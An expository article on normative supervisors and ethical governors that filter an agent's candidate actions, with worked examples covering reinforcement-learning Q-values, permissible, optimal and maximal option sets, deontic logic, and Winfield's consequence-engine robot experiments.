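# Normative supervisors: restricting an agent's actions to the ethically best options

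## What an ethical supervisor does inside an agent

A normative supervisor is a software module that checks the actions an artificial agent could take next, removes the ethically worse ones, and leaves the agent to choose among the rest according to its own goals. It is added to a base agent, a system that pursues some task and would act on its own if there were no supervisor. Researchers have built such modules for weapons systems, small robots, game-playing programs and assistants that run on language models, and have called them ethical governors, ethical layers or consequence engines. This work is part of machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave acceptably towards people.

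### One decision, step by step

A hospital robot carrying a blood sample to the laboratory might turn into a corridor and find a patient ahead, walking slowly with a frame. The robot has four candidate actions: squeeze past, follow close behind, take a longer side corridor, or wait at the corner until the patient has gone. Without a supervisor, it would squeeze past, because that gets the sample to the laboratory soonest.

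With a supervisor, the robot's perception software first works out where the robot and the patient are and which moves are open. The supervisor receives this description and the four candidates, and rules out squeezing past because a norm forbids anything that could knock a patient over. The base agent picks whichever of the other three best serves the delivery. The robot moves, and the cycle starts again from the new position.

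Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, put their supervisor between the component that identifies the agent's situation and the policy, the rule by which the agent picks an action. They warn that in complex surroundings the supervisor can reason about norms only as accurately as the agent perceives the relevant facts. If the robot's sensors miss the patient, the supervisor can't apply the norms that concern the patient.

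To find the action that "serves the delivery best", the agent needs a number it can calculate. In many of these designs that number comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. At each moment the agent is in a state $s$, its description of the current situation. It takes an action $a$, and the environment returns a reward, a number the designers use to measure success at the task, for example +10 for delivering the sample and −1 for every step on the way. Over many trials the agent learns a policy, which assigns an action to each state to maximize the total reward in the long run.

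The quantity that guides this choice is the Q-value. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, gives the standard definition, which written out term by term is:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^n r_n\,\bigr]$$

This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its best policy from then on. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the ways things might turn out, $r_0$ is the reward for taking $a$ now, $r_1$ the reward for the move after it and so on, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The agent does not know these values at the start. In Q-learning, the algorithm that both Alcaraz and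 Neufeld's group use, it begins with guesses and corrects them after every move:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Bigl(R(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Bigr)$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for the move just made, $s'$ is the resulting state, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Each update moves the old guess towards that reward plus the discounted value of the best action available in $s'$. For a trained agent, $Q(s,a)$ is the task value of an action, meaning how well it serves the agent's own goal, ethics aside.

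The general form of a supervisor is now short. Write $A(s)$ for the candidate actions in state $s$. An unsupervised agent takes the action in $A(s)$ with the highest Q-value. A supervisor returns a subset $F(s)\subseteq A(s)$, and the agent takes

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in F(s)}Q(s,a),$$

the action in $F(s)$ with the highest task value. Ethics settles what $F(s)$ contains, and the task settles the rest.

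$F(s)$ must never be empty, or the agent has nothing to do. When every candidate violates some norm, Neufeld and colleagues have the supervisor return a list of "lesser evil" actions. $F(s)$ also cannot contain an action that $A(s)$ lacks, so if the robot's planner never lists the side corridor, the supervisor cannot send the robot there. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) surveyed the systems of their day and found that most only vetoed or ordered the options that the underlying system put forward. In one robot, the controller offered only a limited number of options for practical reasons, and Dennis and Fisher point out that it was therefore already doing some of the ethical work when it drew up the list.

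*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) develops the same idea for safety and calls the filter a shield. It describes the shielded agent as acting in a new environment, which is like the old one except that the unsafe actions are missing from every state. A base agent that trains in this environment learns Q-values that already account for the filter. Neufeld and colleagues attach their supervisor to an agent that has finished training, so its Q-values are calculated as if every action will remain available on later moves. For example, the hospital robot may rate a corridor highly based on a route that squeezes past someone at the far end, where the supervisor will stop it.

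### Before the choice, after it, or both

Some invented numbers for the robot make it easier to compare designs.

| Candidate action | Task value | Violates a norm? | Ethically best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past the patient | 9 | yes | no |
| Follow close behind | 7 | no | no |
| Take the side corridor | 5 | no | yes |
| Wait at the corner | 3 | no | yes |

Suppose for now that the supervisor removes only what a norm forbids. If it filters before the agent chooses, the agent has three options left and follows the patient, for a task value of 7. If it acts after the agent has chosen, the agent proposes squeezing past and the supervisor vetoes that. If the supervisor then substitutes a fixed fallback such as waiting, the agent gets only 3, although a permissible action worth 7 was available. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a known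 weakness of filters that act after the choice, which keep the system safe but can force it into inferior behaviour. Many of these filters step in only when the agent is about to do something unsafe, so they can also leave it oscillating at the edge of the safe region.

The loss depends on the fallback, though. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article, notes that some learning algorithms supply a ranked list of actions, from which the filter can take the second-best. For the robot, the second-best action is following the patient, so filtering before or after it chooses leads to the same move. The gap does not always close in practice. In the experiments of *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), which included a cruise control and an oil pump, agents that chose from a filtered list outperformed agents that a shield corrected afterwards.

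Designers still use vetoes, mostly because they are easy to attach to an agent. The module only needs access to one proposed action and a way to overwrite it. Filtering beforehand requires a base agent that can choose from a restricted set of actions. Several common algorithms have "masked" versions that take a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, but others do not. A supervisor can also do both. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes GRACE, an architecture in which one module specifies which kinds of action are permissible and a guard checks the concrete action the agent then proposes.

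### Forbidding the bad or keeping only the best

Besides where the filter sits, designers choose how much it removes, and the table's last column shows the difference this makes. Following close behind is permissible because it breaks no norm, but it hurries a frail person along, while the side corridor and the corner disturb nobody. A supervisor that keeps only the ethically best candidates, called the best set, returns those two. Task value still decides between them, so the robot takes the side corridor, which has a task value of 5. The stricter filter lowers the delivery's task value by 2 points and spares the patient some anxiety.

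Vetoing actions requires a list of prohibitions and a way to tell when an action falls under one. Keeping only the best actions requires comparing those that are all allowed, which takes a much fuller ethical theory and leaves the base agent fewer options. Designers of shields, by contrast, try to restrict the agent as little as possible.

*Formal Raising* (2026) combines hard constraints, which work as vetoes, with softer properties, which have numerical priorities and are used to rank the options. Suppose one candidate action avoids a minor inconvenience by using a discriminatory criterion, and another causes the inconvenience but does not discriminate. The discriminatory action is inadmissible whenever some candidate violates no hard constraint, so the system does not weigh the discrimination against the inconvenience. Among the softer properties, an assistant that steers a user with misleading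 emotional pressure may violate autonomy (priority 70) and non-manipulation (priority 60), while one that presents the facts, makes a recommendation and leaves the decision to the user satisfies both. The numbers are illustrative, and *Formal Raising* does not present the ordering as a universal ethical truth.

### Why designers keep ethics out of the reward

Designers could do without a supervisor and put a penalty for bad behaviour into the reward, but a large enough task reward would outweigh the penalty. Suppose squeezing past a patient is worth 9 points and following behind is worth 7. A 3-point penalty lowers squeezing past to 6, so the robot follows behind. If the hospital then raises the reward for urgent samples, so that squeezing past is worth 11 before the penalty and 8 after it, the robot squeezes past. Alcaraz makes this objection to AJAR, his own earlier framework, which turns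 ethical verdicts into scores and combines them with the task reward. He argues that this may be acceptable where ethics is a matter of compromise, but that norms are obligations, and scoring them lets the agent trade them for task reward.

A larger penalty would postpone the problem, but it would not solve the other difficulties that Neufeld and colleagues raise. Learned policies poorly handle exceptions, priorities among norms, and duties that arise only once the agent has broken another duty. The most practical difficulty is that a designer who has trained the norms into a policy must retrain it from scratch whenever the norms change. With a separate module, the designer instead edits the norm base, which is the list of norms and definitions that the supervisor applies. Neufeld's group tried eight norm bases on agents that had learned only to play Pac-Man.

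A supervisor that reasons from written norms also makes decisions easier to explain, because it can record which norm ruled out which action. Neufeld's group used such records to find out why violations had happened and to write further norms against them. Jahn and colleagues argue that when a single policy holds both the goals and the norms, nobody can see the grounds for a decision, and the people it affects have no definite point at which to contest it. They call this the "flattening problem". Norms that are only implicit in a neural network also tend to fail in unfamiliar situations.

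Finally, engineers can test a separate module on its own. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a delivery drone. A model built only to decide which moves are safe can ignore the temperature and the drone's destination, and may be small enough to analyze rigorously even when computing the best flight policy is infeasible. Dennis and Fisher report a similar result for ETHAN, an ethical reasoner for unmanned aircraft. Its developers used model checking, an automated search through the states a program can reach, to verify that it chose a plan violating an ethical principle only when every other available plan was worse. Such a proof covers the reasoning but assumes that the plans are described correctly. Separating the module also doesn't prevent errors in its code. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) warns that a small change to the code of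 one robot's ethical layer, even a typo, could completely reverse its priorities.

The case against separation is that including ethics in the reward can shape an agent's whole route. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), agents with a normative term in their reward learned to take a longer, more acceptable path to the goal even when a shorter one was available. A module that only selects actions before the agent executes them can be short-sighted. Alcaraz makes this criticism of an earlier architecture, Jiminy.

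### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

The philosopher James Moor supplied the terms machine ethics uses to distinguish building ethics into a machine's design from having the machine reason about ethics. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, calls a machine an implicit ethical agent if its designers have built ethical considerations, usually safety or security, into it. Examples are a cash machine that checks the customer's funds and limits daily withdrawals, and a cockpit device that warns the pilot of approaching ground. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, work out what to do, and find a resolution when principles conflict. Moor also describes a weaker category, machines whose actions merely have ethical consequences, and a stronger one, full ethical agents such as normal adult humans, who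 have consciousness and free will. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* he recommends that research aim for explicit agents, because they are interesting enough to be worth building and might be feasible.

Supervisors can be implicit or explicit ethical agents in Moor's sense. A shield that enforces one fixed prohibition is closer to the implicit kind, like a cash machine with a withdrawal limit. A module is explicit if it derives from a norm base what the norms require in a situation nobody described to it in advance. Moor concedes that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree, which seems right here. The base agent does not become ethical. Neufeld and colleagues claim only that their supervisor forces an amoral agent to act as a moral one might in certain contexts.

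Dennis and Fisher trace this work to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, whose 2009 governor was meant to veto any use of lethal force that broke the laws of war. From 2014, Alan Winfield's group in Bristol built consequence engines, which simulate a robot's options before it moves. In the same period, Michael and Susan Anderson's GenEth learned from ethicists how to compare two options, and it later chose among six actions for a simulated care robot. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced the term "normative supervisor" in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), which put a theorem prover over a trained game-playing agent. In 2022, *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* moved the module into training, where its verdicts serve as punishments. Besides GRACE, the 2026 designs include Alcaraz's π-NoCCHIO, which trains an agent under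 advisors that argue for different stakeholders, and *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, which combines a continuous estimate of ethical risk with rule checks for robots that handle objects. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) compares five architectures in search and rescue, where an agent ordered to save one victim may come across others. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) objects that governors and consequence engines evaluate single actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of an agent's deviations over the whole course of its behaviour.

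## How the set of ethically best options is defined

A supervisor can test each candidate action against a norm or a threshold, or compare the candidates with one another. The choice of method affects what the base agent does, even when everyone agrees how much harm each action causes.

Suppose the hospital robot must carry a delivery through the wards at night, and its planner finds five routes. The supervisor measures each route's harm by the number of patients it would wake. Quicker routes have a higher task value.

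| Route | Harm (patients woken) | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 9 |
| E | 5 | 10 |

Without a supervisor the robot takes E and wakes five people.

### Four filters on the same five routes

The simplest filter keeps the permissible actions, those that violate no norm in force. If the norm base contains only "do not wake a patient", then A, B and C pass, and the robot takes B because it has the highest task value of the three. Another filter keeps every action that is good enough to meet a threshold. If the threshold allows waking up to two patients, D passes as well, and the robot takes D for a task value of 9. With any veto that tolerates a little harm, the agent will cause as much harm as the veto allows whenever doing so increases task value.

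The remaining two filters need a ranking. Write $x\succeq y$ for "action $x$ is ethically at least as good as action $y$", and $x\succ y$ for "$x$ is better than $y$", which means that $x\succeq y$ holds and $y\succeq x$ does not. Then:

$$\text{Optimal}=\{x\in A(s): x\succeq y\ \text{for every}\ y\in A(s)\}$$

$$\text{Maximal}=\{x\in A(s): \text{there is no}\ y\in A(s)\ \text{with}\ y\succ x\}$$

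An action is optimal if it is at least as good as every other candidate. It is maximal if no other candidate is better. If only the number of woken patients counts, the set of optimal actions and the set of maximal actions both consist of A, B and C.

| Filter | Routes kept | Robot takes | Task value | Patients woken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D, E | E | 10 | 5 |
| Permissible (wake nobody) | A, B, C | B | 7 | 0 |
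| Good enough (wake at most two) | A, B, C, D | D | 9 | 2 |
| Optimal | A, B, C | B | 7 | 0 |
| Maximal | A, B, C | B | 7 | 0 |

The permissible set matches the optimal and maximal sets only because a harmless route exists. If the robot had a squeaky wheel that woke one more patient on every route, the harms would be 1, 1, 1, 3 and 6, and no route would be permissible. The good-enough filter would still keep A, B and C, but if the wheel woke three more patients per route, it would keep nothing either. The optimal and maximal sets would stay the same in both cases, because adding the same amount of harm to every route doesn't change how the routes compare.

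A supervisor that relies on norms or thresholds needs a further procedure for cases where no route passes, such as the lesser-evil list that Neufeld's group used. Comparative filters, by contrast, return the least bad routes even when every route is bad, and they don't indicate when this happens. A designer who wants the robot to call for help in such cases has to add a norm or a threshold.

Critics of the view that people must always bring about the best consequences object that it demands too much. Satisficing consequentialists reply that a less than optimal outcome is permissible if it is good enough. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) turns this idea into a good-enough filter with a separate threshold for each value. In the paper's example, an agent requires a score of at least 1 on a value Q and at least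 2 on a value P. Four outcomes score (2, 1), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (1, 3) on Q and P. The first fails on P and the other three pass. The second passes even though the third equals it on P and beats it on Q, so this kind of filter can keep an option that is plainly worse than another. A supervisor's designer should worry more about how the paper's filter treats indeterminate scores. An agent can mark an outcome's score on a value as indeterminate, and such a score never blocks the outcome, so an action can pass because its outcome was not fully assessed.

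### When the ranking has gaps

If a supervisor can rank every pair of actions consistently, the optimal and maximal sets are the same. They can differ when it can't rank some pairs. The economist Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, illustrates this with a man called Ashraf, who learns that terrorists plan to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, without killing anyone, and also to kill a thousand people somewhere else. He can prevent only one of these. After thinking it through as far as he can, Ashraf may conclude that neither choice is at least as good as the other. Both choices are then maximal, but neither is optimal. He can still rank many other pairs. For example, he may prefer the loss of Nineveh to the destruction of the whole of Syria. If he also had many worse options, he would have reason enough to pick one of these two and reject the rest.

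A supervisor could face the same situation on the night routes if its designers added two considerations to the ranking. Route B takes the robot's camera past an open examination room, while A and C each hold up the nurses for a moment. The designers can't say which is worse, and they don't think the two are equally bad. So A and C tie, and each is incomparable with B, though all three are still better than D and E. The optimal set is empty, because B is not at least as good as A, and neither A nor C is at least as good as B. The maximal set still contains A, B and C, and the robot takes B.

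A supervisor that returned only optimal actions would leave the robot standing in the corridor, like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks. In the usual telling, the donkey is indifferent between them. Sen prefers a version in which it can't work out which haystack is better and starves because it insists on an optimal choice, even though either haystack would be maximal.

The maximal set, by contrast, contains at least one action whenever the list of candidates is finite and the ranking has no cycles. If we start with any action and keep moving to a better one, we never return to an earlier action, so on a finite list we must eventually reach one that no other action beats. A supervisor therefore returns the maximal set as the best set.

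Sen distinguishes two kinds of gaps in a ranking. A gap is assertive if the options remain unranked after the reasoning is finished, as Ashraf's two options do. It is tentative if more information or more thought would close it but the decision is due now. Sen had already pointed out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. Robots presumably meet tentative gaps constantly, because their sensors and computing time are limited. Better hardware would close some of the tentative gaps but none of the assertive ones.

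Sen also doesn't think that gaps in a ranking come from the lack of a common unit. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them, although no unit measures both. Designers can therefore rank many pairs of actions without measuring privacy and delay in a common unit. Where they can't rank the options, Sen holds that reasoning alone doesn't determine which maximal option to take. A supervised agent can use task value to choose among the maximal options.

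### Dominance and obligation

How much harm a night route causes depends on things the robot does not control, such as whether a nurse has left a ward door open. The philosopher John Horty developed a deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission, that starts from this dependence. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) describe this logic and apply it to self-driving cars.

At any moment the future can unfold in many ways. Horty calls each of these a history and assigns it a numerical value. An action $K$ is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has taken it. A background state $S$ is a combination of choices by everyone else. Action $K'$ is at least as good as $K$ if, for every background state $S$,

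$$\text{Value}(h)\le\text{Value}(h')\quad\text{for all}\ h\in K\cap S\ \text{and}\ h'\in K'\cap S.$$

$K'$ dominates $K$ if, whatever the others do, the worst result of $K'$ is no worse than the best result of $K$, and the same does not hold with $K$ and $K'$ swapped. Horty calls the set of undominated actions the optimal set. In Sen's terms it is the maximal set, because no action dominates its members but they need not be at least as good as every alternative. The set is never empty when the agent has finitely many actions.

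An agent ought to bring about a result if every undominated action guarantees it, and it is permitted to bring about a result if it has no obligation to bring about the opposite. In the original night example, where only woken patients count, routes A, B and C are all undominated. The robot has no obligation to take any particular one of them, because the other two are also undominated. It ought to wake nobody, since all three routes guarantee that. If B were the only quiet route, the robot would be obliged to take it. Adding undominated actions can only remove obligations.

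*A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) discusses Horty's betting puzzles, which involve uncertainty. Someone hides a coin, and the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or abstain. A correct bet wins €10 and a wrong one wins nothing. If abstaining also pays nothing, both bets dominate it, because a bet sometimes does better and never does worse. Neither bet dominates the other, so the agent ought to bet but has no obligation to choose heads or to choose tails. If abstaining pays €5, no option dominates any other and the obligation to bet disappears. If abstaining pays €10, it dominates both bets.

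These verdicts come from comparing the options across both positions of the coin. Horty's original definition compares them only for the coin's actual position, because the coin is already lying on the table. Under that definition, if abstaining pays less than €10, only the bet that matches the coin is undominated, so an agent that can't see the coin has an obligation it cannot knowingly meet. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen call this the objective ought and add a subjective one, which compares options across every situation that the agent can't tell apart from the real one. A supervisor has to use the subjective ought, because it has no information about the ward beyond the robot's sensor readings.

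Formal definitions also let engineers derive unintended consequences of a rule. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalized Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Intel's Mobileye division proposed for self-driving cars. One rule is that drivers give right of way and never take it. A first formal version obliged each car not to proceed unless all the others had given way. For a car sliding through a junction on a wet road that could no longer stop, this implied an obligation to make everyone else give way. They reworded the rule so that a car without right of way does not go. Another problem is in the proposal itself, which holds a car responsible only for avoiding accidents between itself and others. Under their formalization, this allows a car to help cause a crash between two other vehicles, for example by braking repeatedly, when it could have avoided doing so.

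### Expected value instead of dominance

Dominance doesn't take probabilities into account, so it can't single out an option in the miners' puzzle. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, nobody knows which, and floodwater is coming. The rescuers can block one shaft, which saves all ten if they guess right and kills all ten if they guess wrong. If they block neither, one miner dies. No option dominates another, because for any two options, each has the better outcome in one of the cases. On average, blocking a shaft at random saves five miners and blocking neither saves nine. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) presents a logic in which an agent ought to take the action with the highest expected deontic value, treating every situation it considers possible as equally likely. If deontic value is the number of miners saved, the rescuers ought to block neither shaft.

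Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022), make a similar change to Horty's logic, for agents that act over many steps and know the probabilities. They call the result expected act utilitarianism, although it does not depend on utilitarian ethics and the values can measure anything. The quality of an action $K$ at moment $m$ is

$$Q(K)=\sum_{m'}\Pr(m'\mid m)\,\max_{K'}Q(K'),$$

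where $m'$ runs over the moments that $K$ may lead to next and $K'$ over the actions available there. When no later choice makes a difference, $Q(K)$ is simply the average value of the histories in $K$, weighted by their probabilities. The actions with the highest quality replace the undominated ones, and an obligation is again whatever all of them guarantee.

In the worked model, the agent first chooses between $K_1$ and $K_2$. Action $K_2$ leads with equal probability to a history worth 10 or one worth 5, so its quality is 7.5. Action $K_1$ leads to a second choice, between $K_3$, which yields 7 for certain, and $K_4$, which yields 8 with probability 0.7 and 4 with probability 0.3, an average of 6.8. The agent would pick $K_3$, so the quality of $K_1$ is 7.0, and $K_2$ is the only optimal action. Both outcomes of $K_2$ have a property labelled B, and one of them also has a property H. The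 agent therefore ought to bring about B, but for H it is only obliged to ensure at least an even chance. Under dominance, $K_1$ would also have been optimal, because its possible values of 7, 8 and 4 overlap with 10 and 5. Since $K_1$ can end without B, the agent would then have had no obligation to bring about B.

Averaging makes the best set smaller and the obligations more specific, but it can hide an unlikely but much worse outcome. Route D's harm of 2 might represent a one-in-five chance of waking ten patients, which would count the same under this logic as waking two for certain.

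### Checking what a trained agent's rewards commit it to

If the value of a history is its discounted sum of rewards, $Q(K)$ is the Q-value of reinforcement learning, and the optimal actions are the ones a perfectly trained agent would take. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use this equivalence to test whether an agent has a particular obligation, such as ensuring a given probability of eventually helping a patient. Their program computes the Q-values from a model of the environment and collects the optimal first actions. For each action, it builds a version of the model in which the agent must start with that action and passes it to PRISM, an existing program that checks properties of probabilistic systems. The agent has the obligation if the property holds in every version. If two first actions tie for best and only one of them guarantees help, the agent has no obligation to help, even if its policy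 always picks that one.

An "obligation" in this sense is something the agent's rewards lead it to ensure, whether or not it is morally right. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas imagine a designer who confirms that a nurse robot is obligated to help patients, then is surprised to find that it is also obligated to sometimes speed away afterwards. To define a supervisor's best set this way, designers would have to calculate $Q$ from ethical values. Checking the task reward the same way would still be useful, because it could reveal where the base agent's goal conflicts with the norms.

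Someone has to propose the obligations for the checker to test, which is difficult because even short formulas can produce more than 100,000 valid obligations. Most are trivial, since anything that is bound to be true counts as obligatory. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore built a search program that learns which obligations a designer finds interesting. They tried it with four computer science graduate students, using a small grid with a cliff and a goal, where each move succeeded 70% of the time. Each student scored 10 random obligations and then 20 rounds of suggestions. The program then generated 10 more obligations, which the student scored in a mix with 10 random ones. The program's suggestions averaged 66 points out of 100 and the random ones 13. One of the suggested obligations, about the chance of reaching the goal, held whatever the agent did first. The pilot is evidence only about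 the search method, because it had four participants and the grid, as its designers acknowledge, has no ethical content.

Obligations can also change as the agent moves. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that, in Horty's logic, an obligation to make something true at the next moment carries over to that moment if the agent acts optimally now. They also give a counterexample showing that the obligation may not carry over if the agent acts suboptimally. If a supervisor recalculates the best set at each step, the obligations may therefore be different after a mistake. Finding a policy that is ethically optimal over a whole sequence of moves is a further problem.

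### Several values in strict order

Supervisors usually have more than one value to apply. Designers who don't want to weigh values against each other can rank them in strict order. The supervisor then compares two options on the most important value and uses the next one only if the first doesn't decide between them. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to whole plans. Its example is a robot that can satisfy only one of two values, "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open". If both values have the same rank, a plan that kills someone and shuts the door is as acceptable as one that kills no one and leaves the door open. Ranking the door value lower makes the second plan better.

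One plan beats another if it satisfies more values at some level and the two do equally well at every level above. Grandi and colleagues give two readings of "more". On the first, the better plan satisfies every value the other does at that level, plus at least one more. A plan that respects only privacy and one that respects only quiet are then incomparable if both values sit on the same level, so the optimal set can be empty. On the second reading, the supervisor counts the satisfied values at that level. This always produces a winner or a tie, so the optimal set is never empty, but it assumes that all values on one level matter equally.

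If, for the night routes, waking nobody is on the top level, keeping the corridors clear is on the level below, and B blocks a corridor, then the first level leaves A, B and C, the second removes B, and the robot takes C, for a task value of 5. Grandi and colleagues also rank the agent's own goals among the levels and call their position the agent's degree of morality. With its goals at the bottom, the agent behaves like a supervised one and takes C. With them between the two ethical levels, it takes B without considering the corridor, and with them at the top, it takes E. They suggest limiting how high the goals can be ranked, so that a robot's task cannot override its safety values.

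Strict priority causes problems when a level contains a finely graded quantity. If the supervisor predicts that one route will wake 0.001 patients on average and another 0.002, it permits only the first, regardless of the lower levels and task value. Some designers therefore add slack, a margin within which differences are ignored. The values used by Grandi and colleagues mostly avoid the problem because a plan either satisfies them or doesn't, so ties are common.

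### A ranking learned from ethicists

Designers write the ranking themselves in all these schemes, whereas the value-driven agent learns it from examples. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, built such an agent in simulation and on a physical robot that assists an elderly person. The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient to take medication, engage a patient who has been immobile, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or return to the position where it looks for tasks.

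Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, explain how it chooses among these six actions. The robot reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no facts, for instance whether the battery is low and whether the patient has refused medication. A decision tree, built from examples by the project's ethicist, converts these facts into a score for each action on each of seven duties, among them minimizing harm to the patient, respecting autonomy and staying ready for work. A positive score means that the action satisfies the duty, a negative one that it violates it. A learned principle then compares the actions two at a time. It subtracts the scores of $a_2$ from those of $a_1$, which gives a difference $\Delta d_i$ for each duty $i$, and $a_1$ is preferable if the differences meet all the minimums in at least one clause $j$:

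$$\Delta d_i\ge v_{i,j}\quad\text{for every duty}\ i.$$

A hypothetical clause might require $a_1$ to be at least 1 point better at preventing harm and no more than 2 points worse at respecting autonomy. If notifying the overseer scores 3 points higher on preventing harm than reminding the patient again and 2 points lower on respecting autonomy, then notifying the overseer is preferable. If it scores 3 points lower on respecting autonomy, this clause does not apply.

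The clauses come from the Andersons' GenEth, which uses pairs of actions for which ethicists agree on the relevant duties, how far each action satisfies or violates them, and which action is preferable. GenEth starts with every minimum at its lowest value and raises selected ones until the principle orders all the judged pairs correctly. The principle may also be correct for pairs that nobody judged, but the training cases do not guarantee that.

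The robot sorts its six actions by this principle and performs the first on the list. For some pairs, however, the principle may rank neither action above the other, and something arbitrary, such as the original order of the list, would then decide. Suppose a principle for the night routes has one clause, which ranks one route above another if it wakes at least one fewer patient. This clause doesn't rank A, B and C against one another, so a sort that leaves such routes in their original order puts A first, even though its task value is 3 and 7 was available. The value-driven agent has no independent task value for choosing between them, because it treats even charging its battery as a question of duty.

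Incomparable actions can cause a worse error. Suppose $x$ is preferable to $z$, and $y$ is incomparable with both. A simple insertion sort given the order $z, y, x$ compares $y$ with $z$, then $x$ with $y$, and changes nothing either time. It never compares $x$ with $z$, so $z$ stays first even though $x$ is preferable to it. A supervisor avoids this error by comparing each action with every other and keeping all those to which no other is preferable. For six actions, this takes at most 30 comparisons.

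## Ranking options by their predicted consequences

In the examples so far, the scores used to rank the options were available in advance. Each night route came with the number of patients it would wake, and the value-driven agent looked its scores up in a decision tree. A consequence engine instead calculates the scores while the robot is working. It is a simulator within the robot's control system that predicts what would happen to the robot and the people nearby if the robot took each candidate action. It then passes the results to a rule that restricts the robot's choice.

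### Scoring four actions

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) introduces the engine with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot can stand still or move ahead left, straight ahead or ahead right. For each action, the simulator predicts how the robot and the person will move, and an evaluator gives each of them a danger score: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for falling into the hole.

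| Candidate action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the human before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

A short rule then uses these scores to select actions. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule returns all the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it returns the action or actions least dangerous for the human. Here only moving ahead right brings her score below 10, so the robot bumps into her. If she were nowhere near, her score would be 0 for every action, and the rule would return the three actions other than moving straight ahead. The base agent could then choose among them by task value.

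A supervisor that could only veto harmful actions would have ruled out moving ahead right because of the collision, and the robot would have let her fall. Winfield and colleagues compare their rule to Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They don't claim that an ethicist would accept the robot as ethical.

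### One "human" in danger, then two

The group tested the idea on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One e-puck, the rescuer, had a consequence engine. Another played the human. It steered around obstacles but couldn't detect the hole, a 60 cm square that existed only in software. The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, so every half second the rescuer could simulate the next 10 seconds for each of about 30 actions. Each action was a move to one point on a 6 by 5 grid around the hole and the rescuer's goal.

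On its own, the rescuer avoided the hole in every run. When the "human" headed for the hole, the rescuer left its course and drove close enough to set off the other robot's obstacle avoidance, which turned it away from the hole every time.

The group then added a second "human", at the same distance from the hole as the first. According to Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), the rescuer saved one "human" in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. In the failed runs there was time to reach one of them, but the rescuer kept switching between the two. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, explains that the engine ran continuously, so the robot could change its decision every half second. Many of the successes were due to chance, because the robots never started at exactly the same place and time. If the engine detected danger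 to one "human" first, the rescuer was already on its way when the other came into danger.

Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing which "human" to save, because they thought it should have an ethical basis, not an engineering one. That is a good reason not to program whom to save, but the failures came from switching between the two, and a rule that made the robot finish a rescue it had begun would not favour either "human" in advance. Running the engine less often would be a poor substitute for such a rule, because the rescuer assumes that the other robot will keep going in a straight line at the same speed. This is never quite true, and frequent new predictions correct the error as the robots get closer.

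### What the robots actually ran

The if-then rule can return several actions, but the e-pucks used a different method that always selected one. It scored each destination by how close it was to the goal. If the simulation showed a "human" in danger, it added a second, stronger score that favoured destinations near that "human". Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, describe the whole calculation as a weighted sum that also included danger to the rescuing robot. The robot took the action with the highest total.

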